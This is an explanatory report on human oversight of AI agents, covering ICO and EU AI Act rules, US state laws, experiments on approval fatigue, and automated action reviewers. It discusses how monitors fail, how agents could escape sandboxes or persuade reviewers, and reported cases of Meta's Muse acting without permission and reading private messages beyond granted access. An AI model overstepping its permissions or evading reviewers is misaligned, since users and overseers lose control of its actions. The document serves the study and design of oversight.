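The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. The draft calls for reviewers with the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* explains to employers that a reviewer must also be able to influence the decision before it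 takes effect and have the authority to change it. For a motorist applying for insurance, this would mean an underwriter who can read her file, knows what the software's score leaves out and can offer her a policy against the software's advice. The underwriter would presumably also need enough time to do this.

The ICO's draft also creates a difficulty for pre-set limits. The ICO does not consider designing or building an automated system to be meaningful involvement by itself, because people do this before any real decision and so cannot directly influence a specific outcome. Suppose an insurer's board decides that its agent may refuse anyone with more than three claims, and the agent then refuses the motorist. Nobody took part in her case, even though people chose the rule. In Schraagen's view, people can control a machine by testing it and setting its constraints before launch. That may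 be sound engineering, but it would probably not meet this legal test. The insurer could still use the agent if it provided the safeguards.

The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, refers to evidence that organisations are inconsistent in how they apply meaningful human involvement. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, final guidance was expected later in 2026, before a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making.

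### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is more specific about what a human overseer must be able to do. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

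Much of Article 14 of the EU AI Act describes a person on the loop, who watches and can step in. It does not generally require anyone to approve each action, and the form of oversight can vary with the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd from a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this requirement for some policing, migration and border uses.

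The Act treats two main groups of systems as high-risk. One is systems used for listed purposes, which include recruitment and dismissal, exam marking, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, asylum and the courts. The other is AI in products that need an independent safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices. The only insurance on the list is life and health cover, so an agent that renews car insurance is probably not high-risk, even though a mistake could leave the motorist driving illegally.

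A system with a listed use can also be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. A provider could therefore argue, as SCHUFA did unsuccessfully, that its agent merely prepares a decision that someone else makes. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a credit-scoring system would stay high-risk.

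None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products, but in July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, a bank that uses an agent to refuse loans has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, but the agent's provider has no duty under Article 14 to make the agent easy to oversee.

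The Act has no separate category for AI agents, so a provider has to classify an agent by its intended purpose. This is hard for a general-purpose agent, which may both sort photos and shortlist job applicants. The Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of high-risk uses. But a provider also needs to know how a person should monitor an agent that works faster than she can check, and Article 14 gives only general aims.

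### American laws that reserve particular acts

Some American states have instead named tasks that software may not perform alone. In August 2025 the governor of Illinois signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. He and the state's professional regulator presented the law as protection for patients (IDFPR, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025). A licensed therapist may use AI to book appointments, process bills and keep notes, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

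The therapist's approval therefore makes the treatment plan lawful, but it doesn't make a chatbot's conversation with the client lawful. Under the Act, reassuring a distressed client is therapeutic communication, so she can't leave that to a chatbot and read the transcript afterwards. This makes sense if the harm can happen during the conversation, because a later review would come too late to prevent it.

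California's legislature passed a similar but looser bill, SB 903, with only one vote against it, as LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, so it is not law. The two compare as follows:

| What the AI would do | Illinois law | California's SB 903 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| Make a therapeutic decision | Not independently | Only with a licensed professional's review and approval |
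| Talk to a client as therapy | Not allowed | Not on its own, unless the federal medical regulator had authorised it |
| Draft a treatment plan | Only with review and approval | Only with review and approval |
| Detect emotions | Not allowed | Only with review and approval |
| Screen patients or judge urgency | Not named separately | Only with review and approval |

SB 903 would have let AI score a standard mental health questionnaire and send the result to a professional. The bill would have barred the AI from using the score to judge the patient's condition or how urgently she needed care, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026). The PHQ-9, a common questionnaire for depression, has nine questions worth up to three points each, and clinicians often treat a total of 10 or more as a sign of possible depression. Two patients may both score 14,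 but one may have answered that she thinks about hurting herself nearly every day. A computer can safely add up the points, but a rule that used only the total would treat both patients as equally urgent. Software could flag that answer, but someone would have to decide beforehand which answers to flag.

TechNet, which represents technology companies, complained that the bill put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help patients reach care faster. The Los Angeles Times' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) reports that TechNet also said every county in California was short of behavioural health workers. If a clinic receives 200 questionnaires a week and a clinician spends three minutes on each, the work takes ten hours that she could have spent with patients.

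Newsom made much the same objection. According to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*, he said SB 903 would limit clinicians' use of tools by "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval". But he did not reject reserving clinical decisions to people, and he signed AB 1979, which bars health providers from using AI to independently perform the clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals. AB 1979 takes effect in January 2027. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 903, plans to reintroduce it.

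Other states differ in how much they reserve for people. Nevada generally limits psychotherapists to administrative uses of AI, while Colorado and Maine let AI recommend treatment if a clinician reviews and approves the output. Utah expressly permits mental health chatbots that disclose they are AI.

Newsom also signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. As National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains, an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer can't use it. In a dispute over a dismissal involving such a system,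 the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

California's No Robo Bosses Act resembles the SCHUFA ruling in that it depends on how far the employer relied on the software's output. The law firm Crowell & Moring believes that rubber-stamping will not satisfy the Act (*California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law*, 2026). But the Act doesn't define "primarily", and it allows a reviewer to check the output against the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker for 12 late starts in three months. A manager who looks at the clock-in records will find 12 late starts and may think he has corroborated the recommendation. Unless he talks to the worker, he won't learn that she was late because the bus company changed its timetable.

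Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, quotes him complaining that it would have imposed notice requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* reports that the vetoed bill covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, and protected independent contractors as well as employees. The new law covers only the discipline and dismissal of employees. An algorithm could still close the account of a delivery driver who works as a contractor, and the law would not protect him, although software may manage him more closely than it manages most employees.

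Reserving a decision to a person also works badly if she will get into trouble for disagreeing with the software. Another vetoed bill, AB 2575, would have prohibited retaliation against health workers for relying on an AI system's advice or declining to. It would also have stopped companies that develop or deploy these systems from escaping liability by pointing to a clinician's failure to override an output, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). Newsom thought that the bill's standard of evidence was impractical and that the labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to apply it. Without protection of this kind, clinicians could be blamed for the system's mistakes, as Elish warned.

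### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

These laws mostly restrict how organisations use AI systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* for a limit earlier, when developers decide what to build. They argue that risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and are most concerned about safety, since some failures could kill people.

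Mitchell and colleagues set out a five-level scale of autonomy. At the lowest level, a model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer has written. At the third, it decides how to use a tool, and at the fourth, it decides which tools to use and when to stop. At the top level, it writes and runs new code, and the system is in control. They then consider how rising autonomy affects values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. For some values, the effects are mixed, because an agent that needs less guidance is also more helpful. For others, more autonomy magnifies weaknesses that the underlying model already has.

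Accuracy is one concern, because an early mistake in a long task can lead to others. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent with complete freedom to write and run code might override human control altogether.

Critics reply that the risk depends at least as much on an agent's task and permissions as on its autonomy, and Feng and colleagues' distinction between autonomy and agency supports them. A simple agent with access to the motorist's insurance account could cancel her policy, while one that writes code all night in a secure sandbox can do little harm. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, saying that the risks and benefits of semi-autonomous systems depend on the task's complexity and the kind of human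 involvement as well as the degree of autonomy. They base their case on earlier research, product descriptions and industry surveys, and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

It is also unclear how much they would prohibit. They define a fully autonomous agent in their main argument as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", but their scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level. A ban based on the scale would cover ordinary coding agents, which many companies now use every day. A ban based on the main argument would still allow agents to write code within limits that people enforce, which is compatible with bounded autonomy in the loose sense.

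The critics' reply has weaknesses too. A developer that releases an agent may have little control over the permissions users give it. One user may keep it in a sandbox, while another connects it to her email and bank account. The critics also assume that the agent will stay within its permissions, but the NCSC warns that agents could escape a sandbox.

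## Whether human approval catches mistakes

Human approval catches mistakes only if the person approving notices them, and sceptics doubt that people reliably do. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts that call for a person to oversee an algorithm, and compared them with research on how people use algorithms' advice. Some of the policies restrict decisions that are solely automated. Others let a person depart from the algorithm's advice, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight.

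Green found little evidence that any of these forms of human oversight works. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an employee who merely approves them. Giving employees real discretion helps less than it should, because people often follow an algorithm's wrong recommendations and overrule its correct ones. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often made the opposite error, overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial.

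Green's larger complaint is that the requirement gives false assurance. Officials become comfortable with a faulty system because a person is checking it, and that person then takes the blame. The same thing could happen with agents. Suppose 2% of an agent's insurance renewals are faulty and reviewers catch 30% of the faults. If a comparison site let the agent handle 1,000 renewals without review, 20 faults would get through. If the approval step persuaded the site to give the agent 1,500 renewals, 21 faults would get through, one more than without a reviewer.

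Green would instead require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit it for public review before using it. But most of the research concerns advice on predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where nobody can look up the right answer the way the motorist can look up her mileage. Green also cites a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania did override many of an algorithm's errors. We therefore need newer experiments to learn how well people oversee agents.

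### Experiments with people overseeing agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The researchers controlled the agent's first attempt at each task. Two attempts were correct, two failed a visible check, and two passed the check but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

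Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than the required check, but often the extra work could not have revealed the problem. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would probably not reveal this, but entering a £20 charge and a £20 refund would, because the balance should be zero.

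Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases, and fixed it in 26 of those. In the other 36 cases, they fixed two. More skilled programmers fixed more defects, from 17% among beginners to 57% among the most advanced, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The overall fix rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, because participants fixed 8% of them in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest.

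A larger test, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), produced a much lower figure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

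Fatigue may explain this, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had reached 50 requests may have been approving them quickly from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment, with no project of their own at risk. Anthropic published the figure while announcing that an automated check would replace manual approval as the default for most individual and team subscribers, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

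People did better in an experiment closer to the motorist's situation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that the people who approved every action individually blocked roughly 60% of this overreach. They had only 18 requests to answer, in plain language, and had just practised judging similar actions.

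Catch rates of 14%, 39% and 60% vary too widely to give a single figure for human approval. The experiments differed in how long people worked, how much they understood and how visible the mistake was, but people did not come close to catching everything in any of them.

Researchers described this problem long before AI agents existed. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating routine work leaves people to monitor the machine while depriving them of the practice they need to take over. Later work on automation bias distinguished two kinds of error. People may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite evidence against it. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which Green cites, found that the bias also affects experts and persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify.

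Newer experiments show that people can miss mistakes even when they check, whereas automation bias describes people who defer to the machine and stop checking. Most of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did check, but many chose checks that could not have found the fault. Telling such people to be more careful may achieve little. Agents also ask for approval far more often than older decision aids did, which can lead to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention because they have to approve so much.

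### What users do with approval requests

Companies' records show how often users approve agents' requests, but not how often they should have refused. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that many are clicking by reflex. The rate alone doesn't show this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of the requests from an agent that is right 98% of the time. Anthropic's better evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, although a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach.

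There is stronger evidence that many people avoid approval requests altogether. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have run Claude Code with its permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In a separate count of standing rules that users write themselves, 5% of users allow any typed command, and another 43% allow any Python program or something similar, which in practice permits almost as much. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports the same kind of rule among a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI.

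Smaller studies suggest why. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they grew less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. If a provider expands an agent's powers because its user always says yes, it may be mistaking the user's fatigue for trust.

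*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request gave the user too little information; some reports count under both. Because the reports cover only things that went wrong, they can't show how many incidents approval prevented.

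Some people who stop approving each action watch the agent instead. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 experienced developers and likewise found that they set controls beforehand, planned with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed its work afterwards.

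Not every interruption catches a mistake, though. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%, but in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching is a reasonable substitute for approval when the user is a developer, who can usually restore an earlier version of a file. It would work poorly for the motorist, who could see the agent pay the wrong insurer but be too late to stop it.

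### An invented example with 200 proposals

This invented example shows how a reviewer's available time affects what she misses. An agent at the comparison site makes 200 proposals in a day, four of them faulty, and one employee reviews them.

| How she reviews | Time | Share of faults caught among those she checks | Faults missed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minute on every proposal | 3 hours 20 minutes | 90% | 0.4 |
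| Five seconds on every proposal | 17 minutes | 30% | 2.8 |
| A minute on the 20 riskiest, which contain two of the faults | 20 minutes | 90% | 2.2 |

In the last row, she catches an average of 1.8 of the two faults she looks for and misses the other two. She catches more faults than she would by skimming everything, but takes three minutes longer. If she then spent five seconds on each of the remaining 180 proposals, she would miss an average of 1.6 faults, and the whole review would take 35 minutes.

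The advantage of selective review depends mostly on how well someone can pick out the risky proposals. If the 20 contained three of the faults, she would miss only 1.3. If they contained one, she would miss 3.1, which is worse than skimming. If they were chosen at random, she would catch hardly any and miss about 3.6 on average.

The 90% catch rate is also optimistic. At the 39% that Dissanayake and colleagues measured, she would miss 2.4 faults if she spent a minute on every proposal, and 3.2 if she spent a minute on each of the 20 riskiest. The example also assumes that she reads the last proposal as carefully as the first. If her catch rate fell steadily from 90% to 30% over the afternoon, and the faults were spread evenly, she would miss 1.6 even if she spent the full 3 hours 20 minutes.

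So far every fault has counted the same. Suppose the two faults among the riskiest 20 proposals are wrong cancellations that cost £2,000 each, and the other two are clerical errors that cost £50 each. The expected loss is then £410 if she spends a minute on every proposal, £2,870 if she skims them all, and £500 if she spends a minute on each of the riskiest 20. Selective review prevents nearly as much loss as full review in a tenth of the time. These figures leave out sound proposals that she wrongly rejects. If she rejected 5% of the 196 sound ones, she would delay about ten customers.

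### Fewer requests and better information

The example supports asking less often, but people don't necessarily answer more carefully when they get fewer requests. Yan let one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9. It also lowered the share of overreach they blocked by about 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) compared with people who approved each action.

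The rules themselves did little harm. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them. People approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs, so he can't say which feature made the difference. Perhaps people who had already thought about spending money in general felt they had half agreed to it when the request came. The group also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent setting rules.

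Which cases people review can matter as much as how many. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. Presumably the second was better at sending people the cases it would have got wrong.

Another approach accepts that people will click "Always Allow" and limits what that click permits. The system tested in *Options, Not Clicks* tied each standing permission to a boundary, such as emails to addresses at one company, so a hasty click does less damage even if nobody reads the request more carefully. Participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as people using the ordinary version granted standing permissions.

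Showing reviewers the agent's reasons is less promising. Green reports that explanations did not help people use algorithms' predictions better, and sometimes led them to trust wrong advice more. Anthropic met a similar problem with an automated reviewer for Claude Code's actions. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's commentary, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. When Anthropic included the commentary and the results of earlier steps, the reviewer did worse at judging actions that went too far.

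Facts about an action are more useful than reasons for it, but many approval requests contain very few facts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of existing designs, finds that the usual request shows a single line of raw computer code, and some contain only the question "Allow this action?" In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, one request to run an installation file looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the file contained. For the motorist, "Annual mileage: 8,000 (last year: 11,000)" would be more useful than a paragraph on why the agent chose the policy.

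### Planted errors and second reviewers

An employer can also plant known mistakes among the real proposals and tell the reviewer afterwards whether she caught them. Dissanayake and colleagues did something similar by showing participants their results after the first three tasks. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the rise, but one participant said he had begun to suspect a trap and checked more thoroughly.

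Seeing an error may not keep reviewers alert for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. If it holds up, an employer would have to plant errors often to keep reviewers alert, and one planted error in 200 proposals would do very little.

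Planted errors may be more valuable for measuring what share of errors a reviewer catches, which is the evidence Green wants before anyone relies on that reviewer. Estimating a catch rate of about 30% to within ten percentage points takes around 80 planted errors, or five a day for 16 working days. The software must make sure that a planted error can't take effect if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic's software did this by changing only the text on the screen.

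Approval speed is a warning sign that is easier to measure. Valente (2026), in *The Interposition Problem*, a personal contribution to a European Commission discussion platform, suggests testing for large numbers of very quick approvals, which may mean that people are no longer reading. This fits the coding experiment, where participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on the ones they didn't. Slow approvals are weaker evidence of careful reading, since the reviewer may have been doing something else.

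AI companies prefer an automated second reviewer, which doesn't get tired. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 dangerous commands that the company had shown to people. When an action would take the coding agent outside its sandbox, OpenAI's version sends it to a separate reviewing agent. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 720 went to the reviewing agent. It refused seven, and only three of those refusals stopped the work to ask a person. In tests, it refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped.

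Real cases may be harder, since an earlier version of Anthropic's check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asked Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes had not agreed to let it overwrite a project's shared history. An automated reviewer of the motorist's agent could make the same mistake with the instruction "sort out the insurance".

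Anthropic's figures suggest that having a person review commands after the automated check would add little. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. People caught six of those, but would have caught about 16 (13.6%) if their mistakes had been unrelated to the machine's. The commands the machine missed may have been less obvious, and so harder for people to catch too. Two human reviewers could also share blind spots. If each catches 30% of the four faults in the invented example, together they miss an average of about 2.0 when their mistakes are independent, but 2.8 when they always overlook the same things, which is no better than one reviewer alone.

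Neither company claims that its reviewer is enough. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer, and that it isn't designed to catch a model strategically hiding its intentions. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Evidence that does not come from the agent

Even a careful reviewer needs something to check the agent's account against. In *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board on its proposed practices, Shankar S says firms should ask whether three things are independent of the AI system: what prompts a person to look, what information that person has, and the means of stopping the system. If any of them depends on the system, he says, the firm should treat the oversight as part of the system and compensate for the weakness.

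His main example is an arrangement, mentioned in the FSB's report, in which people step in when an AI system gives its own output a low confidence score. He points out that this fails when the system gives a wrong output a high confidence score, because no one is then called in to check it. He adds that if many banks relied on confidence scores from the same underlying model, one flaw in the model could cause them all to miss a problem at the same time.

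Shankar S is an independent adviser who promotes his own standard for relying on AI, and his submission makes an argument without testing it experimentally. But the coding experiment gives it some support. Participants fixed most of the defects when they had evidence that could expose them, and hardly any when they didn't. Some of that gap must reflect skill, because better programmers are more likely to think of the right test and to understand the result.

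The comparison site could apply his three questions to the motorist's mileage. British garages record a car's mileage at its MOT, the yearly roadworthiness test for cars more than three years old, and anyone can look up the results online. A program separate from the agent could subtract one year's reading from the next, compare the result with the mileage on the form, and hold the payment if they differed by more than 1,000 miles. The motorist would then get a request showing both figures, only one of them supplied by the agent. The discrepancy would trigger the request, rather than the agent's own uncertainty.

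The automated reviewers are only partly independent of the agents they check. Anthropic's reviewer ignores the agent's commentary and can block an action without the agent's cooperation, but it runs on another Claude model. OpenAI's reviewer is a separate Codex agent that checks Codex. Two models from the same company may well miss the same mistakes.

Outside records also can't settle every question. An MOT history can show that 8,000 miles is wrong, but no database records whether the motorist would accept a tracking device in her car to save £70. The site has to ask her, even if she sometimes answers without thinking.

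## Which actions need approval, and whose

Because people read only some approval requests carefully, someone has to decide which actions deserve one. The usual criteria are whether anyone can undo the action, how much money it involves, whether it changes someone's legal position, whether it exposes sensitive data and whether it affects other people. They often disagree, even within one insurance renewal:

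| Step | Can she undo it? | Money at stake | Legal effect | Sensitive data | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request quotes | No, the insurers already have her details | None | None | Past claims, perhaps her health | Anyone she names as a second driver |
| Declare the mileage | Yes, until she makes a claim | Part of a future claim | Yes | No | No |
| Buy the policy | Mostly, for 14 days | £590 | Yes | Card details | No |
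| Cancel the old policy | Not once she has driven without cover | Very little at first | Yes | No | Other road users |

The purchase costs the most, but it is one of the easier steps to reverse, because UK customers can usually cancel a new car insurance policy within 14 days and pay for little more than the cover they have used. If the agent needed approval only for steps costing more than £100, it would stop at the purchase but not at the cancellation step. It would have to stop at all four steps if meeting any one of the five criteria were enough to require approval, and at none of them if a step had to meet all five.

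One way to combine the criteria is to estimate the harm that would remain after the motorist had tried to put things right. Asking her is worthwhile if

chance of a mistake × loss she could not recover × chance that she notices it when asked

is greater than the cost of asking. Suppose each request costs her 50p worth of time and she notices 60% of mistakes. If the agent picks a bad policy 2% of the time, and getting out of it costs her £30, asking before the purchase saves her an average of 36p, which is less than it costs. If the agent gets the cancellation date wrong 0.5% of the time, and a gap in cover costs her £2,000 on average, asking saves her £6.

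The first result holds only if she spots the bad policy within 14 days. If she discovers a £1,500 excess only after an accident, the purchase needs approval too. The calculation also leaves out any loss to other people.

Consumers seem to care about reversibility as well. Lewis Silkin, citing the DRCF's research, reports that they worry far more about an unauthorised payment that nobody can undo than about a bad café recommendation. This may help explain why far more people trust AI to compare prices than to place an order.

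People who already use an agent behave differently. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 25% of Muse's active users shopped with it and that their average purchase was above $200, according to Tyagi, in *Amazon, Meta Reportedly Discuss Restoring Muse Shopping Bot Access*. But these people had chosen to install a shopping agent, and Meta says Muse asks them before it buys anything. Someone could use Muse every week and still tell a survey that she doesn't trust AI to place an order for her. Muse may not always ask, though. One Meta employee reported that it booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*.

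Official texts also differ in how they sort actions. The Singapore Consensus uses an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, while Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Illinois names particular tasks, such as drafting a treatment plan. A rule that names tasks is easier to follow, since a therapist doesn't have to work out whether a plan is "significant", but it doesn't cover tasks that lawmakers didn't think of.

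### When small steps add up

An agent can have a large effect through steps that are each too small to need approval. Suppose the motorist lets her agent spend up to £50 at a time without asking, and it adds breakdown cover for £45, legal cover for £28, windscreen cover for £20, key cover for £15 and excess protection for £40. The agent has spent £148 on extras without asking for her approval.

A running total would catch this. If the agent had to ask for approval whenever its unapproved spending would pass £50, it would stop at the legal cover. The total has to cover a long enough period, though, because one that reset every night would still allow £350 a week.

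Regular payments need similar treatment. One Meta employee testing Muse said it had mistakenly signed his dog up for insurance at $888 a month, up from the $200 he had paid before, according to UA.News' *Meta employees report possible Muse access to Signal chats*, relaying Ars Technica. Under a rule that counted only the first payment, the increase would be $688, but over a year he would pay $8,256 more. Meta told Ars Technica that employees have different versions of Muse from the public.

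Other combinations of steps can't be added up to a total. An agent could turn off the old policy's automatic renewal, move the insurer's reminders to a folder the motorist never opens, and postpone buying the new policy while it looks for a better price. Each step is free, and she could reverse it on the day, but together they could leave her without insurance. No rule about single steps would detect the problem. A better safeguard would be to check the result by asking each evening whether she will have valid cover the next day.

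Conversations can drift in the same way. According to Nonalgorithmic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, notes that a conversational device may begin by informing a patient and end by directing her. It would be hard to say which message needed a doctor's approval.

### Harm without an action

An agent can also do harm by reading or displaying information, without buying, sending or changing anything. Meta employees reported several cases in the weeks between Muse's American and British launches. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, one employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She said she had not given it access to other apps. A colleague then found that Meta had given Muse permission by default to see notifications on Android phones.

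Reuters repeated the test with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. Muse read Signal messages through notifications on an Android phone, and through screenshots and accessibility tools on an Apple laptop. Both times it relied on permissions from its initial setup and bypassed the "Connector" tool that Meta provides for linking apps. The same requests failed on an iPhone. *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* (IBTimes UK) points out that none of this broke Signal's encryption, because the messages were already readable on the device.

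Another employee was chatting to Muse about fishing when it gave him balances for two bank accounts. He said he had never discussed banking with it, and Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. Meta called the cases Reuters had found "isolated incidents". It said many of the suspected mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, in which a model makes things up, and that it had already dealt with them.

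Requiring the employee's approval before Muse displayed the balances would not have helped much. If the balances belonged to a stranger, the employee would have had to see them to know what he was approving, and he had no right to approve showing them. If Muse had invented them, he might have approved a false figure and later relied on it.

Approval is more useful earlier, before an agent opens a new source of information, and the request should include what the agent will use the source for. The first employee would have learned far more from "Read your Signal notifications so that Muse can remind you to reply" than from a general request to see notifications. Meta's spokesman said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant. That may be literally true of the setup screen, but a person who allows notifications there may not realise that she has also allowed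 an AI agent to read her sister's messages.

A privacy setting also has to work. In a proposed class action filed on 27 November, two users of Perplexity's Comet browser allege that the company kept collecting the addresses of websites they visited after they turned off tracking. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports that one had used Comet to research child custody proceedings. Perplexity did not immediately respond, and no court has ruled on the claim.

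### Delegated steps and "always allow"

An agent may pass parts of a task to other agents. The motorist's agent might have one agent collect quotes, another complete the form and a third cancel the old policy. If she approved only the overall plan, it is unclear how much of their work she approved. Under the law of agency, a human agent generally can't delegate a task unless the principal has agreed, explicitly or implicitly.

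A person's approval of an agent's plan could reasonably cover a step the agent delegates to another agent if the plan specified who would receive money or data, and how much. It should not cover a step that the first agent would have had to ask about if it had acted alone. Otherwise an agent could avoid any approval requirement by giving the job to another agent.

Limits can also weaken as agents pass work on. If the motorist's agent has a cap of £700 and gives the same cap to three others, they can spend £2,100 between them unless all three draw on one total. Her agent may also leave out her £300 limit on the excess and ask the others only for "the cheapest comprehensive policy". If the cancelling agent asks for approval, the agent that gave it the task may answer, and the log would then show a request and an approval that no person had seen. Lewis Silkin reports that some respondents to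 the DRCF wanted traceable logs of agents' actions, because it is harder to work out who is responsible when several agents are involved. Such logs should show whether each approval came from a person.

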